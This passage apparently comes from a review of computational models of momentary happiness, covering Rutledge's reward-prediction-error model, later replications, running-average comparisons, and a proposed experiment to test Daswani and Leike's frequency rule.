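| 0.99 | 36 | 356.4 | 91% |

For players whose γ is near 1, the good news dominates, but this is unrealistic for a game of only 30 choices. At γ = 0.99, the estimate counts the equivalent of 100 more choices, even after the last one.

The assumption about the current choice may also have made the predictions worse. If the sure amount is higher than the gamble's mean and the player takes it, the reward is what the player expected. The formula then gives a happiness of zero, whether the sure amount was 10 points or 100. Rutledge and colleagues divided the smartphone players into 92 groups of 200, and in every group larger sure amounts were associated with higher happiness.

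### Later tests of Rutledge's model

In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the behavioural experiment and registered their analysis plan in advance. They mostly confirmed the original results. They also looked for links between personality traits and how people respond to rewards, but found none.

*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rutledge's model, with an added drift in mood over time, to gambling data from 1,142 people in four samples. The model explained between 47% and 69% of the variation in ratings on average, and surprises again had more weight than expected values.

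Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, reached a different conclusion about expectations. They asked people to rate their mood in every trial of a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz and a set of puzzles. The model that best explained the ratings used only the feedback people received, not expected value. However, in the lottery, the task closest to Rutledge's, this model performed better than one in which mood drifts in a straight line for only 54% of participants.

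Their results also cast doubt on values of γ fitted to 11 ratings per person. In simulations, fewer ratings made it harder to identify the correct model. When participants repeated the tasks two weeks later, their forgetting factors correlated with the earlier ones at only about 0.2 in the quiz and the puzzles, and not significantly in the lottery.

### When people have to learn the chances

In all these gambling tasks, players can see the odds. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people repeatedly chose which of two racing cars to bet on. The screen showed how many points each car would pay, but players had to learn each car's chance of winning from earlier races. In a stable task, the better car won 80% of the 80 races. In a volatile task, the two cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 races.

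The players' choices did not fit the plain frequency rule. Blain and Rutledge modelled the learned chances with a constant-step average, and the mean step was 0.16 in the stable task and 0.47 in the volatile one. In the long run, these averages are about as noisy as plain averages of 12 and 3 races, respectively. Players relied mainly on recent races even in the stable task, where every race was equally informative.

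The next table shows how much of the variation in happiness several models explained.

| What happiness depends on | Stable task | Volatile task |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at winning or losing | 50% | 44% |
| Surprise at the number of points | 38% | 39% |
| Points compared with the player's average | 36% | 44% |
| Learned chance of winning, plus surprise at winning or losing | 58% | 62% |
| Recent wins and losses | 57% | 63% |

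The third model is the closest to the frequency rule, although it uses the average over the whole task instead of the average so far. It did no better than the other simple models. The last model does not include expectations, but it performed about as well as the best model that does. After Blain and Rutledge accounted for wins and losses, a higher learned chance of winning was associated with slightly lower happiness in the stable task, as expected if happiness depends on surprise. But the correlation was only −0.06, and they found no clear effect in the volatile task.

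Players could learn the chances without tracking average points. In their reply to reviewers, Blain and Rutledge say they would expect happiness to follow surprises about points in a task where people have to learn the size of the rewards.

### A direct comparison with the running average

*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a model in which the expected reward is the plain average of all previous outcomes, as under the frequency rule. The paper compared this model with Rutledge's, where the expectation is the current gamble's mean, and with a version that uses the previous outcome instead. Each model predicted every mood rating from the person's earlier ratings. The table shows the median squared errors.

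| Task | Average of all outcomes | Current gamble's mean | Previous outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random surprises | 0.0165 | 0.0171 | 0.0187 |
| Blocks of good and bad surprises | 0.0088 | 0.0097 | 0.0141 |
| Blocks adjusted to each person's mood | 0.0137 | 0.0160 | 0.0179 |
| Adjusted blocks, adolescents | 0.0066 | 0.0077 | 0.0093 |

The running average did best in every task. Its advantage over the gamble's mean was about 4% with random surprises and about 14% in the two tasks with adjusted blocks. The running-average model also has no separate term for sure amounts, but this does not explain its success, since removing that term from Rutledge's model made the predictions worse.

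This is the best evidence that a plain average of past rewards helps to explain how people feel, but it is weaker evidence that people use the average as a forecast. In the model, a high average raises mood directly but also lowers it by making the next outcome less of a pleasant surprise. Keren and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger, so a good record improved mood overall. In a payout based on the frequency rule, a high average only reduces happiness. Players may have felt better because they had done well, whatever they expected next. Keren and colleagues also note that mathematically equivalent models could support other interpretations.

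In their model, early outcomes have a lasting influence because they are part of every later average. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found a similar effect in people's happiness after talking to a chatbot. It modelled their happiness using the difference between the expected and actual sentiment of each message, and found that both early and recent differences mattered.

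Over longer periods, equal weights seem less plausible. Daswani and Leike cite research on lottery winners, accident victims and people who marry or divorce, most of which found that happiness eventually returned to its earlier level. They attribute this to people learning to predict their new rewards correctly. But under the frequency rule, the surprise at a permanent change halves only once the new period is as long as the whole earlier record, so someone whose life improved at 40 would still feel half the initial surprise at 80.

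### An experiment to isolate the frequency rule

A better test would give people no information about future rewards except the rewards they have already received. Players could open a series of boxes containing points, without seeing any odds or possible amounts. Every few rounds, the experimenter would ask how many points they expect from the rest of the game, and pay them for accurate answers. This would measure the value estimate without relying on any theory of happiness. The experimenter could then test Daswani and Leike's definition using separate happiness ratings.

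The experimenter could also set the discount factor instead of fitting it. If the game had a known 10% chance of ending after each round, that would correspond to γ = 0.9, as long as another round was certain to follow the question. The analysis would need a separate parameter for how quickly past happiness fades.

An experiment could distinguish the frequency rule from rules that favour recent rewards by giving two groups different early rewards but the same recent ones. Suppose that in each of the first ten rounds group A gets 2 points and group B gets 10, and that in each of the next ten both groups get 6. The table shows each rule's prediction after round 20, and the temporal difference error if both groups get 6 again in round 21.

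| Rule | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Error, group A | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40 | 80 | +2.9 | −2.9 |
| Constant step of 0.3 | 59 | 61 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Latest reward only | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If people use the frequency rule and Daswani and Leike's definition is correct, group A should be pleased with the 6 points and group B disappointed. If people are instead happier when they have earned more, group B should be happier. In a real experiment, the rewards would have to vary more, so that players don't just notice that the last ten were identical.

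An experimenter could test the good news separately by changing the chance that the game ends. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, group A's surprise at the 6 points is still 2, but the predicted error rises from 2.9 to 11.4. The experimenter could also present the same surprise early and late in the game. Under the frequency rule, a surprise in round 40 should change a player's forecast half as much as an equal surprise in round 20.
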